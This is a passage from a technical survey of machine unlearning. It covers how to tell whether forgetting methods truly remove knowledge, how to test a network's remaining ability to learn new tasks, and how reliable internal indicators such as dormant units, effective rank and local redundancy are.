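μ sets how fast the damage grows, and ε₀ limits how much a small move could improve the other material. With γ = 0.5, K = 1, μ = 2 and ε₀ = 0.1, the loss is at least 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. The result requires ε₀ to be below μγ/(2K), which keeps the loss positive.

Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about growing damage is strong. It comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it implies that every large change in the weights is harmful. The argument about fine-tuned facts is also limited. In TOFU, the same fine-tuning adds the facts that the model should keep, so restoring the old weights would erase those too.

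The experiments are better evidence than the proof, but they cover only models that handle images. Chew and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, both to teach the invented facts and to apply the forgetting methods. This may have made the invented facts unusually easy to undo. A fast drop in performance also doesn't show that the facts were removed. Still, the result agrees with Deeb and Roger's finding that two methods made birthdays taught by fine-tuning much harder to recover than facts learned in pretraining.

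Benchmarks built on invented facts are likely to overstate how well a forgetting method will work on knowledge from pretraining. Six of the eight earlier image-and-text benchmarks that Chew and colleagues list rely on facts added by fine-tuning. Invented facts are still useful for checking metrics, because researchers know exactly which networks trained on them. But a metric that detects them reliably may do worse on a fact that a model learned in many forms from thousands of documents.

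Tests on real knowledge can mislead too if they use only one kind of question. After RMU, the Qwen model's accuracy on classification questions fell from 88.8% to 2.5% when the questions showed pictures of the people and objects it was meant to forget, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when they gave the names in text. The model still had most of the knowledge but no longer connected the pictures with it.

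### Larger models and metrics as targets

A known-history check for pretrained knowledge would require researchers to pretrain many networks with and without the same material, which is practical only for small models. The filtered and unfiltered models of O'Brien and colleagues come closest, but there are too few of them to give a reliable AUC. Filtering out a whole subject also tests something broader than the loss of particular facts. Cutoffs from small models need caution too. Lee and colleagues propose counting a network as erased if its Unlearning Depth Score exceeds 0.77, but that cutoff is based on 1-billion-parameter models and one set of invented authors.

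A metric may also become less informative once developers use it to choose or train their networks. Dorna and colleagues ran 27 tuning trials for each forgetting method and selected networks by their forgetting and usefulness scores. For gradient difference, the selected network was the one that had gone far past the reference. Gradient difference ranked first of the eight methods on forgetting and usefulness alone, but last when the ranking also included privacy, which measures closeness to the reference and was not used in the selection.

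The same problem affects more sophisticated metrics. When Lee and colleagues included the Unlearning Depth Score in their selection criteria, the score of the selected NPO network rose by 0.199. Some increase is likely whenever a score helps decide which network is selected, so the rise is not independent evidence of deeper removal.

Training a network to do well on a metric would be a harder test of the metric than choosing among finished networks. The Unlearning Depth Score, for example, uses activations only at the positions where the model predicts the answer. Training could scramble those activations so that the original model can no longer decode them, while the facts stay in the weights. The known-history pools would not expose this failure, because nobody trained their networks to lower the score.

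Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one metric out of training and selection. They could also test a metric on treated networks that are known to still hold the facts, such as Deeb and Roger's model with the birthdays in its frozen first half. If training the second half to lower the metric's score makes the birthdays seem gone, the metric is no longer a reliable sign of removal.

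## Testing whether the network can still learn new tasks

A developer who plans to keep training a network after applying a forgetting method needs to know how well it can still learn, as well as what it has lost. The ability to learn new tasks, called plasticity, includes both fitting the new training data and generalising, which means giving correct answers on examples outside those data. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, measure fitting and generalisation separately because a network can memorise every training answer and still fail on new examples.

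### Why performance on retained tasks is not enough

High accuracy on the retain set shows that the current weights still give the right outputs, but it doesn't measure whether the network can learn new tasks. Learning depends on how the outputs change when the weights change, and networks with identical outputs can differ greatly in this, as in the two-weight example from Rosati and colleagues.

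Methods that protect old tasks can make new ones harder to learn. In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of software agents on a sequence of kitchen layouts in the cooking game Overcooked. The table shows results for the easiest layouts. Forgetting is the average share of its score on earlier layouts that a pair later lost. Forward transfer is negative if the pair learned new layouts more slowly than a pair trained from scratch.

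| Method | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | −0.32 |
| AGEM (adjusts updates that conflict with stored experience) | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| EWC (penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier) | 0.02 | −0.58 |
| PackNet (freezes part of the network for each task) | 0.00 | −0.05 |

EWC and PackNet both preserved almost everything, but EWC learned new layouts far more slowly than PackNet. Testing only the old layouts would have missed this difference.

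A short test can also miss a network's loss of the ability to learn. EWC's average score was 1.60 after 10 layouts, where 1 is the best that a single agent could do, but 0.23 after 100. A version of EWC that gradually relaxes its protection of older tasks scored 1.55 after 10 layouts and 1.45 after 100. Tomilin and colleagues explain that the penalties in ordinary EWC accumulate until the network can hardly change.

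### The direct test

To measure plasticity after a forgetting method, testers can train the network on something new and compare its progress with that of other networks:

1. Choose several new tasks unrelated to the forget set. For a classifier that has forgotten trucks, recognising species of flower is a better choice than recognising vans, which may depend on the same features as trucks.
2. Take the treated network, the original model and a freshly initialised network of the same design. Give all three the same new output layer for the task.
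3. Train them on the same examples for the same number of steps, with the learning rate tuned separately for each network.
4. Record accuracy at fixed intervals, on both the training examples and unseen ones.
5. Repeat the test with several seeds and compare the curves.

The comparison with the original model measures the effect of the forgetting method, and the one with the fresh network shows whether the remaining knowledge helps or hinders learning. A retrained reference is a useful fourth network, because leaving data out of training can itself make some new tasks harder to learn.

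Two ratios summarise the curves:

Final-performance ratio = final accuracy of the treated network / final accuracy of the comparison network

Area ratio = area under the treated network's curve / area under the comparison network's curve

The first depends only on where the networks end up, while the second also reflects how quickly they get there. Suppose the networks learn to recognise ten species of flower, with these accuracies on unseen pictures:

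| Steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 50% | 66% | 76% | 80% |
| Treated network | 10% | 30% | 46% | 64% | 76% |
| Fresh network | 10% | 20% | 30% | 44% | 60% |

The final-performance ratio against the original model is 76/80, or 0.95. Joining the points with straight lines and dividing the area under each curve by 800 steps gives the average accuracy over the run, which is 67.8% for the original model, 56.0% for the treated network and 40.3% for the fresh one. The area ratio is 56.0/67.8, or 0.83. The treated network almost catches up with the original model by the end, but it learns noticeably more slowly.

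The two ratios are 1.27 and 1.39 when measured against the fresh network. The treated network still benefits from its earlier training, but the forgetting method has removed some of that benefit. A tester who compared it only with the fresh network would have found no problem.

Both ratios include correct guesses. Subtracting the 10% accuracy expected from guessing lowers the area ratio against the original model from 0.83 to 0.80. The correction matters more when accuracy is close to chance.

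Tomilin and colleagues use a related formula for forward transfer:

Forward transfer = (area − area from scratch) / (1 − area from scratch)

This works well for accuracy, which cannot exceed 1. But scores in their game can exceed 1 when agents cooperate well, so the denominator can become very small or negative. The differences between methods in the first table are large, but their exact sizes should be treated with caution.

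### How networks lose plasticity

Research on this problem grew out of attempts to update networks without starting again. In 2020, Ash and Adams reported that networks that start from trained weights learn faster but generalise worse than networks trained from scratch. Researchers often reproduce the effect with a "warm start", in which they train a network on part of a dataset and then on all of it. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues published a study in *Nature* on how networks lose plasticity as they learn a long series of tasks. Their remedy is to reset units that contribute little.

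Liu and Mou's experiments illustrate both parts of plasticity. In one, a small network learned the same images of handwritten digits in every task, but each task gave every image a new random label. This tests only fitting, since random labels follow no rule that could apply to other images. Training accuracy fell from 100% on early tasks to chance after 50 tasks. In another, each task shuffled the pixels of handwritten characters in a new way but kept the labels the same, so Liu and Mou could test the network on unseen images. Test accuracy fell by only about 10% over 100 tasks. The choice of task can therefore change how severe the problem appears.

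Their main question was whether sudden changes between tasks are responsible. To change random labels gradually, they first blend each old label with a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability, and then blend in the new label. With α rising from 0 to 1, the target is

(1 − 2α) · old label + 2α · uniform, for α up to ½

(2α − 1) · new label + (2 − 2α) · uniform, for α from ½

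With ten classes and α = 0.25, for example, the old label has a probability of 0.55 and each of the others 0.05. In one experiment, sudden changes caused a large drop in accuracy after about 20 tasks, but the network kept nearly perfect accuracy throughout when α rose in steps of 0.02. Steps of 0.5 gave an intermediate result.

Liu and Mou explain that a small change moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them, while a sudden change can leave the network stuck with a poor solution. They prove a version of this for an idealised case in which the loss keeps the same basic shape from one small step to the next. Another reason may be that halfway through each transition, the network trains to give every class the same probability, so it has to give up the old labels before it learns the new ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because a method that mixes old and new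 examples in changing proportions, with no such midpoint, also worked well in their language experiments.

Liu and Mou argue that much of the earlier research may exaggerate the problem for networks whose data change slowly, because it used sudden changes. But forgetting methods usually make a sudden change, so the earlier results may be the better guide for them.

Language models can lose plasticity on some tasks but not others. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trained a model on about 100 million tokens of medical research text from PubMed. At several points they took a copy and fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, programming tasks or general questions. Later copies learned all three more slowly but learned further PubMed text as well as before. Testers should therefore choose tasks that also differ from the network's recent training.

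Restoring the output layer to its earlier weights recovered part of the lost ability, and also resetting the last four layers recovered a little more. Ren and colleagues present this as a way to locate the problem but don't recommend it as a repair, because the restored layer may also lose useful things it learned from the medical text.

### Resets

If old training interferes with new learning, removing some of it may help. A full reset restores plasticity but erases everything the network knows. Shrink-and-perturb, which Ash and Adams introduced, shrinks the weights and adds random noise, like the partial reset that Lee and colleagues used against relearning. The developer has to choose how strong to make the reset, because a weak one may restore too little plasticity and a strong one may destroy useful knowledge.

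Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, choose the new weights by solving an optimisation problem. A layer's weight matrix W stretches some directions of its input and shrinks others. FIRE looks for the closest matrix W̃ that does neither:

minimise ‖W − W̃‖², subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

The double bars have the same meaning as in the formula for CKA, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. The solution is

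W̃ = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

FIRE's ideal solution keeps the directions that the layer learned but sets all the stretching factors to 1. For example, if a layer doubles one feature and reduces another to a tenth, the solution passes both on at their original strength. Its squared distance from the old weights is (2 − 1)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.81. A full reset would also discard the directions.

Computing this exactly is slow for large networks, so FIRE uses an approximation that first scales the whole matrix down and then repeatedly replaces each stretching factor s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Han and colleagues found that five rounds were enough for good results and added less than 1% to the training time. Five rounds do not always get close to the ideal, though. In the example, the strong feature ends up at 1.00, but the weak one only reaches about 0.37.

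The comparison covered image classifiers, a small language model and agents that play games or control a simulated robot. In the warm-start test, the image classifiers trained on 10% of a dataset and then on all of it. FIRE generalised best on two of the three combinations of network and dataset. On the third, which used a vision transformer, a reset guided by the training data did better. When new data arrived in stages, full resets caused a sharp drop in accuracy each time, and FIRE caused little or none.

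The language model trained first on Wikipedia articles and then on a mixture of the same articles and other web pages. A full reset gave worse results than no reset. Shrink-and-perturb helped, and FIRE helped more, even though Han and colleagues tuned only shrink-and-perturb. In the game-playing tests, however, a full reset was often competitive with FIRE. Erasing old knowledge is worthwhile only if the network learns enough afterwards to make up for the loss.

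All of these experiments let the network keep training on its old data, so it could relearn whatever the reset had removed. They show how well a network learns after a reset, but not how much it would remember without the old data, which should be gone after a deletion request. FIRE also strengthens weak features, which could bring back information that a forgetting method had only weakened. Developers who reset a network after applying a forgetting method should therefore repeat the recovery tests.

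### Forgetting during fine-tuning

Selective forgetting might help in a similar way when a language model's existing knowledge conflicts with a new task. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five sets of questions: school mathematics, elementary science, the sentiment of short texts, dentistry and psychology. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on one set while making it forget material from the others.

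The original pretraining data were not available, so the researchers asked the model questions from the other sets and used its own answers as the forget set. They then gave each answer x a score for how much it seemed to conflict with the new task:

Conflict(x) = ½ · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − α · gᵢ(x) − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ is one of the model's weights and gᵢ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x for that weight, so θᵢ − α · gᵢ(x) is the weight after one small training step on x. θᵢ* is the weight's value after fine-tuning on the new task, and Fᵢ measures how much the weight matters for that task. An answer scores high if training on it would leave important weights far from their fine-tuned values.

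Fine-tuning used one high-scoring answer for every seven examples of the new task. It trained the model on the examples as usual and applied a weak form of gradient ascent to the high-scoring answers. The table shows the results when the forget set came from all four other subjects. The last three columns show the ratio of final performance to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

| New task | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Forgetting at regular intervals | Forgetting at random times | Forgetting first |
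|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.7% | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Science | 43.0% | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Sentiment | 49.6% | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Dentistry | 36.9% | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Psychology | 46.4% | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

Forgetting at regular intervals improved all five results, raising average accuracy from 39.1% to 40.9%. An 8-billion-parameter model also improved on all five, with relative gains in accuracy of 0.8% to 7.9% over ordinary fine-tuning.

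These gains are small, and the comparison favours the new method because it used more computation. To calculate the conflict scores, the researchers had to fine-tune the model on the new task, then compute a gradient for every candidate answer. Ordinary fine-tuning lasted only one epoch, and might have closed some of the gap if given the same amount of computation.

It is also unclear whether the improvement came from removing conflicting knowledge. If it did, the exact timing of the forgetting shouldn't matter much. But when the model forgot at random times, with the same ratio of forgetting to learning, four of the five results were no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. However, forgetting high-scoring answers gave better and steadier results than forgetting low-scoring ones, so what the model forgot did make some difference.

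### When forgetting makes learning harder

The last column of the table comes close to the direct test of plasticity, because the model finished forgetting before it started learning the new task. Jiang and colleagues tried 25 combinations of forgotten and new material. Accuracy on the new task was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning in 14 of them, higher in 10 and the same in one. The median change was a drop of only 3.5%, but a few drops were severe. In the worst case, accuracy on science questions fell by 73.9%, from 43.0% to about 11%.

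Jiang and colleagues suggest that early forgetting damaged basic knowledge that the model needed later. Part of the fall could also come from the answer format. The scoring accepted only replies containing "The answer is", so a model that had learned the science but stopped using this phrase would also have failed. Recording the whole learning curve would help separate these explanations, since a model usually relearns a phrase much faster than a subject.

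The experiment used gradient ascent without a retain set, which often damages networks, so it may overstate the risk for gentler methods. It also didn't compare the treated model with a freshly initialised one. A fresh model would probably have learned very little from such small datasets, and the treated model may still have performed far better.

O'Brien et al. and Yang et al. fine-tuned treated models on harmless material to see whether the forgotten knowledge would return. The same kind of run can measure plasticity if the tester also records how quickly the treated model learns the harmless material and compares that with how quickly the original model learns it.

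This measurement is especially important after training meant to make a model resist fine-tuning. The developers want the model to learn dangerous material slowly, but their users may want to fine-tune it for translation or customer service. The models that Glarou and Jaggi trained to suppress medicine performed well on the retained text and were slow to learn medical text. We can't tell from either result how quickly they would learn law. If the resistance is specific to medicine, the area ratio should be well below 1 for medical text and close to 1 for law. If the ratio is low for both, the training has made the model harder to teach in general.

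### Repeated unlearning requests

People may ask for their data to be deleted at any time, so a developer may have to apply a forgetting method to the same network repeatedly. In *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (August 2026), Shi, Xu and colleagues tested five methods on image classifiers with long series of deletion requests. In one version of the test, each request covered a random 1% of the training images, and in the other, each covered a whole class.

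When the requests were to forget random images, all five methods worked less well as requests accumulated. On the last request, accuracy on the images to be forgotten was on average about 33.2% higher than when the same methods handled a single request. When the requests were to forget whole classes, three methods showed the same decline. The other two, random labels and SalUn, continued to work fairly well on each new request, but the network could again recognize many classes it had forgotten earlier. With SalUn, these included most of the classes from requests 35 to 60.

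Shi and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified linear model. They write the weights after request t as

θₜ = Aₜ · θₜ₋₁ − cₜ

where the matrix Aₜ and the vector cₜ depend on the data to be forgotten and retained. If the requests all push the weights along a shared direction, and forgetting outweighs retention there, each Aₜ enlarges the weights in that direction by a factor of at least 1 + ρ. With ρ = 0.05, 50 requests would enlarge them more than elevenfold. For the weights to stay within bounds, later updates must either avoid that direction, which weakens new forgetting, or push back along it, which may undo old forgetting. In the experiments, updates did become smaller as forgetting got worse. That fits the explanation, although the mathematics covers only linear models and networks that behave almost like them.

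Some of the classes may return for a simpler reason. If the random labels that both methods train on include classes from earlier requests, each new request teaches the network to use the forgotten labels again. But accuracy returns only if the network also applies those labels to the right pictures, so the earlier requests had probably suppressed the classes without removing them.

The results for random images are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues count lower accuracy as better forgetting, but a rise in accuracy might sometimes bring the treated network closer to the retrained reference.

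Shi and colleagues measured "plasticity collapse" by testing the networks' ability to forget again, and did not train them on any new tasks. A network might resist further forgetting along the direction that the requests share and still learn a new task by changing its weights in other directions. It might also become slow to learn while still forgetting well. To measure learning directly, a tester could copy the network after the 1st, 10th and 50th requests and train each copy on the same unrelated task.

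## Internal signs that a network has lost the ability to learn

A direct test of plasticity takes several training runs per network, and its result depends on the choice of tasks. Researchers have therefore looked for quantities inside a network that would predict, without further training, how well it can still learn. Most of these take little time to measure. In *Local Redundancy*, Cheng (2026) trained an image classifier on 500 tasks. Each task took about 10 seconds, and measuring the size of the weights added 0.003 seconds.

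### Dormant units

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. If a unit's input is negative for every example, its output and its gradient are both zero, so training can't change its incoming weights. For example, a unit that computes 2x − 5 before the ReLU step outputs zero for every x below 2.5. If all the data lie between 0 and 1, small changes to the 2 or the −5 don't affect the output, so gradient descent doesn't change either number.

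*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) counts a unit as dead if it outputs zero for all of 2,000 random images. A looser definition compares each unit with the rest of its layer:

score(i) = average |activation of unit i| / average |activation| of all units in the layer

Units that score below a small threshold, such as 0.01, count as dormant. In a layer of four units with average activations of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the scores are also 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the dormant share is 25%.

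*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent keeps a dormant unit's incoming weights fixed for as long as the unit stays off. It also proves that units that have become copies of one another remain copies, as units do in a network whose weights are all equal. In small networks, adding noise of 1% of the gradient's size to one training step was enough to start separating the copies. Counting dormant units doesn't detect these copies, because they are active.

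### Effective rank

Effective rank can detect copies because it measures how varied a layer's activations are. Testers put the activations in a table, as for CKA, and calculate its singular values σ, which measure how far the activations extend along each of several perpendicular directions:

pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

With singular values (1, 1, 1, 1), every pᵢ is 0.25, the sum is ln 4, and the effective rank is 4. With (3.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the pᵢ are 0.925, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.025. The sum is 0.072 + 0.277 = 0.349, and the effective rank is e^0.349, or 1.42. The ordinary rank, which counts the singular values above zero, is 4 in both cases. Some studies use the 99% energy rank, the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the sum of their squares. It is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

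A low effective rank should matter because a new output layer can distinguish examples only by the differences that remain in their activations. If nearly all the variation lies along one direction, the network has to amplify the variation along other directions before it can use it.

### Weight norm, singular values and curvature

The weight norm, √(Σθᵢ²), is the overall size of the weights. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that in a network whose normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights, multiplying the weights by c leaves the outputs unchanged and divides the gradient by c. If the weights grow tenfold, each plain gradient step becomes a tenth as large, so the relative change in the weights is a hundredth as large.

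The largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix W is the most that the layer can stretch any input:

σmax(W) = max ‖Wx‖ / ‖x‖

If ten layers can each double their input, together they could enlarge it up to 1,024 times. A small change in the early weights might then change the output drastically and make training unstable.

Curvature describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and *V-Simba* (2026) measures sharpness as its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. On the loss ½λθ², which has curvature λ, a gradient descent step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 5 halves the distance to the minimum at every step, while a curvature of 30 doubles it, so training diverges.

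Too little curvature in the loss may also make it harder for a network to learn. The Hessian rank counts the directions in which the loss curves noticeably, and *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) attributes the loss of plasticity to these directions disappearing. The Hessian of a ResNet-18 would have more than 100 trillion entries, so testers can only approximate it. They also need labelled examples from the new task, because the Hessian depends on that task's loss.

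Han and colleagues prove that several of these indicators are linked. They measure a layer's distance from FIRE's ideal as ‖WᵀW − I‖. A small distance guarantees limited sharpness, a high effective rank and similar activity across units. At a distance of 0.5, for instance, every unit's activity score is at least 0.58, far above the threshold for dormancy. Han and colleagues assume idealised inputs, and they don't prove that a layer far from the ideal learns badly.

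### Do the indicators predict learning?

In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, the number of dead units rose, the weights grew larger, and effective rank fell as a network became worse at learning. But *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) warns that any two quantities that drift steadily during training can look correlated.

Later comparisons gave mixed results. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that software agents' rewards correlated with both weight size and the number of dead units, but that adding dead units to weight size did not improve predictions of training performance. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found no indicator that correlated strongly and consistently with later test accuracy across datasets and architectures. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023)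 shows that the sign of the correlation can also change. For example, a larger weight norm was associated with better learning on some tasks and worse learning on others.

Weight norm and effective rank are not always reliable signs of lost plasticity. In *Directions of Curvature*, a ReLU network lost plasticity although its weight norm had levelled off, while a linear network's weight norm kept growing without any loss of plasticity. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) also reports growing weights in a linear network that kept its plasticity. In *PRIME* (2026), an agent with 40–45% dormant units had a higher effective rank than one with 10–18%, probably because noisy activations inflated the rank.

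*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) reviews these failures and proves that a network can have a nearly perfect rank and be unable to learn a task at all. A simple version has 100 inputs and one hidden layer. Each of the first 98 inputs activates its own unit, and the last two activate nothing, so the effective rank is 98 out of 100. All the output weights are zero. The new task requires an output of +1 for the 99th input, −1 for the 100th and 0 for the others. The network is wrong only on the two inputs that activate no unit, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the network.

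If the task instead required +1 and −1 for the first two inputs, the same network could learn it easily. Any indicator that ignores the labels gives both tasks the same score. Such an exact coincidence is unlikely in practice, so Wang and colleagues also tested the indicators on trained networks. They saved small networks at many points during a long series of tasks, then trained each one on a new task for 100 steps and measured the fraction by which its loss fell. The table shows how often each indicator ranked two networks correctly.

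| Indicator | Slowly changing regression | Digits with shuffled pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| 99% energy rank | 69.4% | 84.4% |
| Hessian rank | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.9% | 39.1% |

Optimization readiness is their own indicator:

OR = (‖g‖² / L) · (‖g‖² / average ‖ĝ‖²)

Here L is the loss on the new task, g is its gradient over all available examples, and ĝ is its gradient on a small random batch. The first factor measures the strength of the gradient, and the second measures how well the gradients from different batches agree. The high accuracy of this measure is unsurprising because it uses the new task's labels and gradients, which makes it close to a one-step version of the direct test.

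The share of active units performed worse than chance on the digits. However, the scoring counts ties as errors, which penalises indicators with few possible values. In the regression task, the network had ten hidden units, so the share of active units could take only 11 values.

*Load Balancing Neurons* (Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling, 2026) compared ordinary training with several methods for preserving plasticity. The two benchmarks were a long series of two-class ImageNet tasks and a version of CIFAR-100 that added classes gradually.

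| Indicator | ImageNet tasks | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 92 after ordinary training, 257–333 with the methods that used batch normalisation | No reliable order |
| Largest singular value | Ordinary training ranked only fifth, despite having the most dormant units | Highest in the networks with the most dormant units |
| Weight size | Mainly separated networks with and without batch normalisation | Lowest in the networks with the most dormant units |

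The last result contradicts the usual expectation that large weights are a bad sign. Robine and colleagues explain that dormant units receive no gradient, but weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks all weights slightly, still acts on them. A small weight norm can therefore mean that much of the network has stopped learning.

They recommend looking at each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs for which it is active. A unit that is always on doesn't count as dormant, but it only passes on a weighted sum, which adds little to what the network can compute. On the ImageNet tasks, resetting dormant units left many units active for 75–95% of inputs, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. There is no simple target for firing rates, because the most accurate network on that benchmark had rates spread across the whole range.

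An average over the whole network can also hide a problem in a few layers. In Robine and colleagues' ordinary network, the first two layers stayed active while the later ones collapsed. *Vision Transformers That Never Stop Learning* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that effective rank stayed stable in the early blocks of a vision transformer but fell rapidly in the deeper ones.

Most indicators also depend on how the network's weights are scaled. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But the unit's activations shrink by a factor of 1,000, so it may count as dormant. Rosati and colleagues found that such rescaling does affect learning, but the change in an indicator may not match the size of that effect.

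Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, confirmed the effect of rescaling with a short direct test. They trained a copy of each network on a new task for 100 updates and recorded the average fall in its loss. They then tried to predict this fall from 748 measurements, including weight norms, ranks, activation statistics and gradient norms. On a task reserved for the final test, the typical error was 1.33 standard deviations. Guessing the same value every time would give an error of about 1 if the results varied as much as those used to fit the prediction. The test covered only six training histories, but it suggests that even many measurements together may not predict learning on an unfamiliar task.

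### Local redundancy

Cheng's alternative, local redundancy, comes from information theory. Suppose someone must predict a list of labels without knowing which model in a family best describes them. Redundancy is their worst-case extra loss compared with the best-fitting model. For local redundancy, the family is all the networks reachable from the current one by a single small gradient step on any data.

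For a fixed set of inputs, the redundancy is

ln Σ (highest probability that any network in the family gives to a labelling)

where the sum covers every possible labelling. Suppose there is one input with two possible labels, and the current network gives each a probability of 0.5. If a small step can raise either one to 0.6, the redundancy is ln(0.6 + 0.6), or 0.18. If no step can change the output, it is ln(0.5 + 0.5), or 0. A network therefore scores high if it could quickly fit many different labellings.

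Nobody can add up every labelling of thousands of images, so Cheng derives a lower bound from a synthetic memorization task. The tester generates pictures of random rectangles and circles and draws each label at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. A gradient step of size ε lowers the loss on these labels by about ε‖∇L‖². Averaged over the random labels, this gives

local redundancy ≥ ε · E[‖∇L‖²] + terms of order ε²

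The bound follows because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. When the tester draws labels from the network's own predictions, the labels' uncertainty cancels the network's average starting loss, leaving only the improvement. The tester calculates the gradient but never trains the network on the pictures. In Cheng's timing run, this added 1.65% to the training time.

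To test the measure, Cheng trained a network on a long series of two-class ImageNet tasks and correlated each indicator with average accuracy on the next ten tasks, after removing the overall trend.

| Indicator | Correlation with later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Local redundancy | 0.089 |
| Distance from the initial weights | 0.073 |
| Weight norm | 0.046 |
| Dormant share | 0.034 |
| Gradient norm on the real task | 0.016 |

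Local redundancy ranked first, but its correlation of 0.089 explains only about 0.8% of the remaining variation. The tasks differed randomly in difficulty, which limits how well any indicator could perform. The squared gradient norm also depends on the scale of the weights. Cheng trained with AdamW, which largely compensates for the size of the gradient, so some differences in the score may have had little effect on learning.

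In a second experiment, Cheng used the indicators to choose which saved copy of a forecasting network to fine-tune on new data. The usual choice, the copy with the lowest validation loss, gave an average error of 0.1952. Choosing the copy with the highest local redundancy lowered the error to 0.1937, while choosing by dormant share or weight norm did slightly worse than the usual choice. The best result, 0.1918, came from briefly training a new output layer on each copy with data from the new task and using the results to choose. When such data are available, this short test may be worth the extra training.

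### What the indicators would show after forgetting

Researchers have measured some of these indicators after applying methods meant to restore plasticity. In Robine and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, 50.0% of units were dormant after ordinary training, compared with 19.5% with shrink-and-perturb and 62.3% with a method that repeatedly reset dormant units. In Sun and colleagues' vision transformer, resetting little-used units helped only slightly.

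The timing of the measurement also matters. Hofmann and Mäder reset the 25 least active of the 128 units in each hidden layer every 400 updates. Their short training test clearly detected the change immediately after a reset, but not 100 or 200 updates later.

None of these experiments involved making a network forget chosen data. The next table is therefore inferred from the definitions, for a ReLU network without biases or normalisation layers.

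| Operation | Dormant share | Effective rank | Weight norm | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the output unit for a class | Same | Same | Slightly lower | Same or lower |
| Set some hidden units' weights to zero | Higher | Higher or lower | Lower | Same or lower |
| Halve every weight | Same | Same | Half | Half |
| Apply gradient ascent repeatedly | Unclear | Unclear | Probably higher | Probably higher |

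Deleting hidden units that dominate a layer can raise its effective rank. In the earlier example, removing a unit responsible for the singular value of 3.7 would leave (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and raise the effective rank from 1.42 to 3. Curvature is hard to infer for any of these operations because it also depends on the new task.

The prediction for gradient ascent comes from Shi and colleagues' linear model, in which repeated requests to forget data can enlarge the weights. Training on retained data that strongly overlap with the forget set can prevent this growth.

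Local redundancy could be misleading after gradient ascent if the network has become almost certain of its wrong answers. Labels drawn from its predictions would then nearly always match those answers and produce little gradient. With two labels at probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the expected squared gradient at the output is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for an even split. But if a new task requires the unlikely label, the squared gradient is almost 1, so the network might learn the correction quickly despite its low score.

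## Reading the three measurements together

A network relearns forgotten material slowly if it has really lost that material, but also if it has become bad at learning in general. Damage can therefore be mistaken for removal in a relearning test. It can also be mistaken for removal in an output test, because a badly damaged network gives few correct answers about anything. To tell damage from removal, testers have to measure how fast the same network learns something else.

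### Four silent networks

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the forgotten list consists of arbitrary pairs of names and code numbers, and the control list is another of the same kind and length that none of the networks has seen. A fresh network learns the control list in 100 steps. Four treated networks, A to D, no longer give any of the forgotten answers. Testers train one copy of each on the forgotten list and another on the control list. They tune the learning rate separately for every run because the scale of the weights also affects how fast a network learns.

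| Network | Steps, forgotten list | Steps, control list | Savings | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 0.80 | Suppression |
| B | 100 | 100 | 0 | Consistent with removal |
| C | 500 | 500 | 0 | General loss of plasticity |
| D | 500 | 100 | −4 | Resistance specific to the forgotten list |

A tester who looked only at the forgotten list would rank C and D as tied for first, and could not tell B from C using savings alone. Interpreting the results requires both step counts and the fresh network's 100 steps.

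Network A probably kept most of the list. Before accepting this, testers should confirm that a network that never saw the forgotten list also needs about 100 steps, to rule out that the list is simply easier. They can then retrain A on half of the pairs and test it on the other half, as Deeb and Roger did.

Network B shows no trace of earlier learning, but its weights may still contain the list, as in the one-weight model of Rosati and colleagues. Probes, activation patching and rounding could each detect information that relearning missed. If they also find nothing, the list is more likely to have been removed, but this is still not certain.

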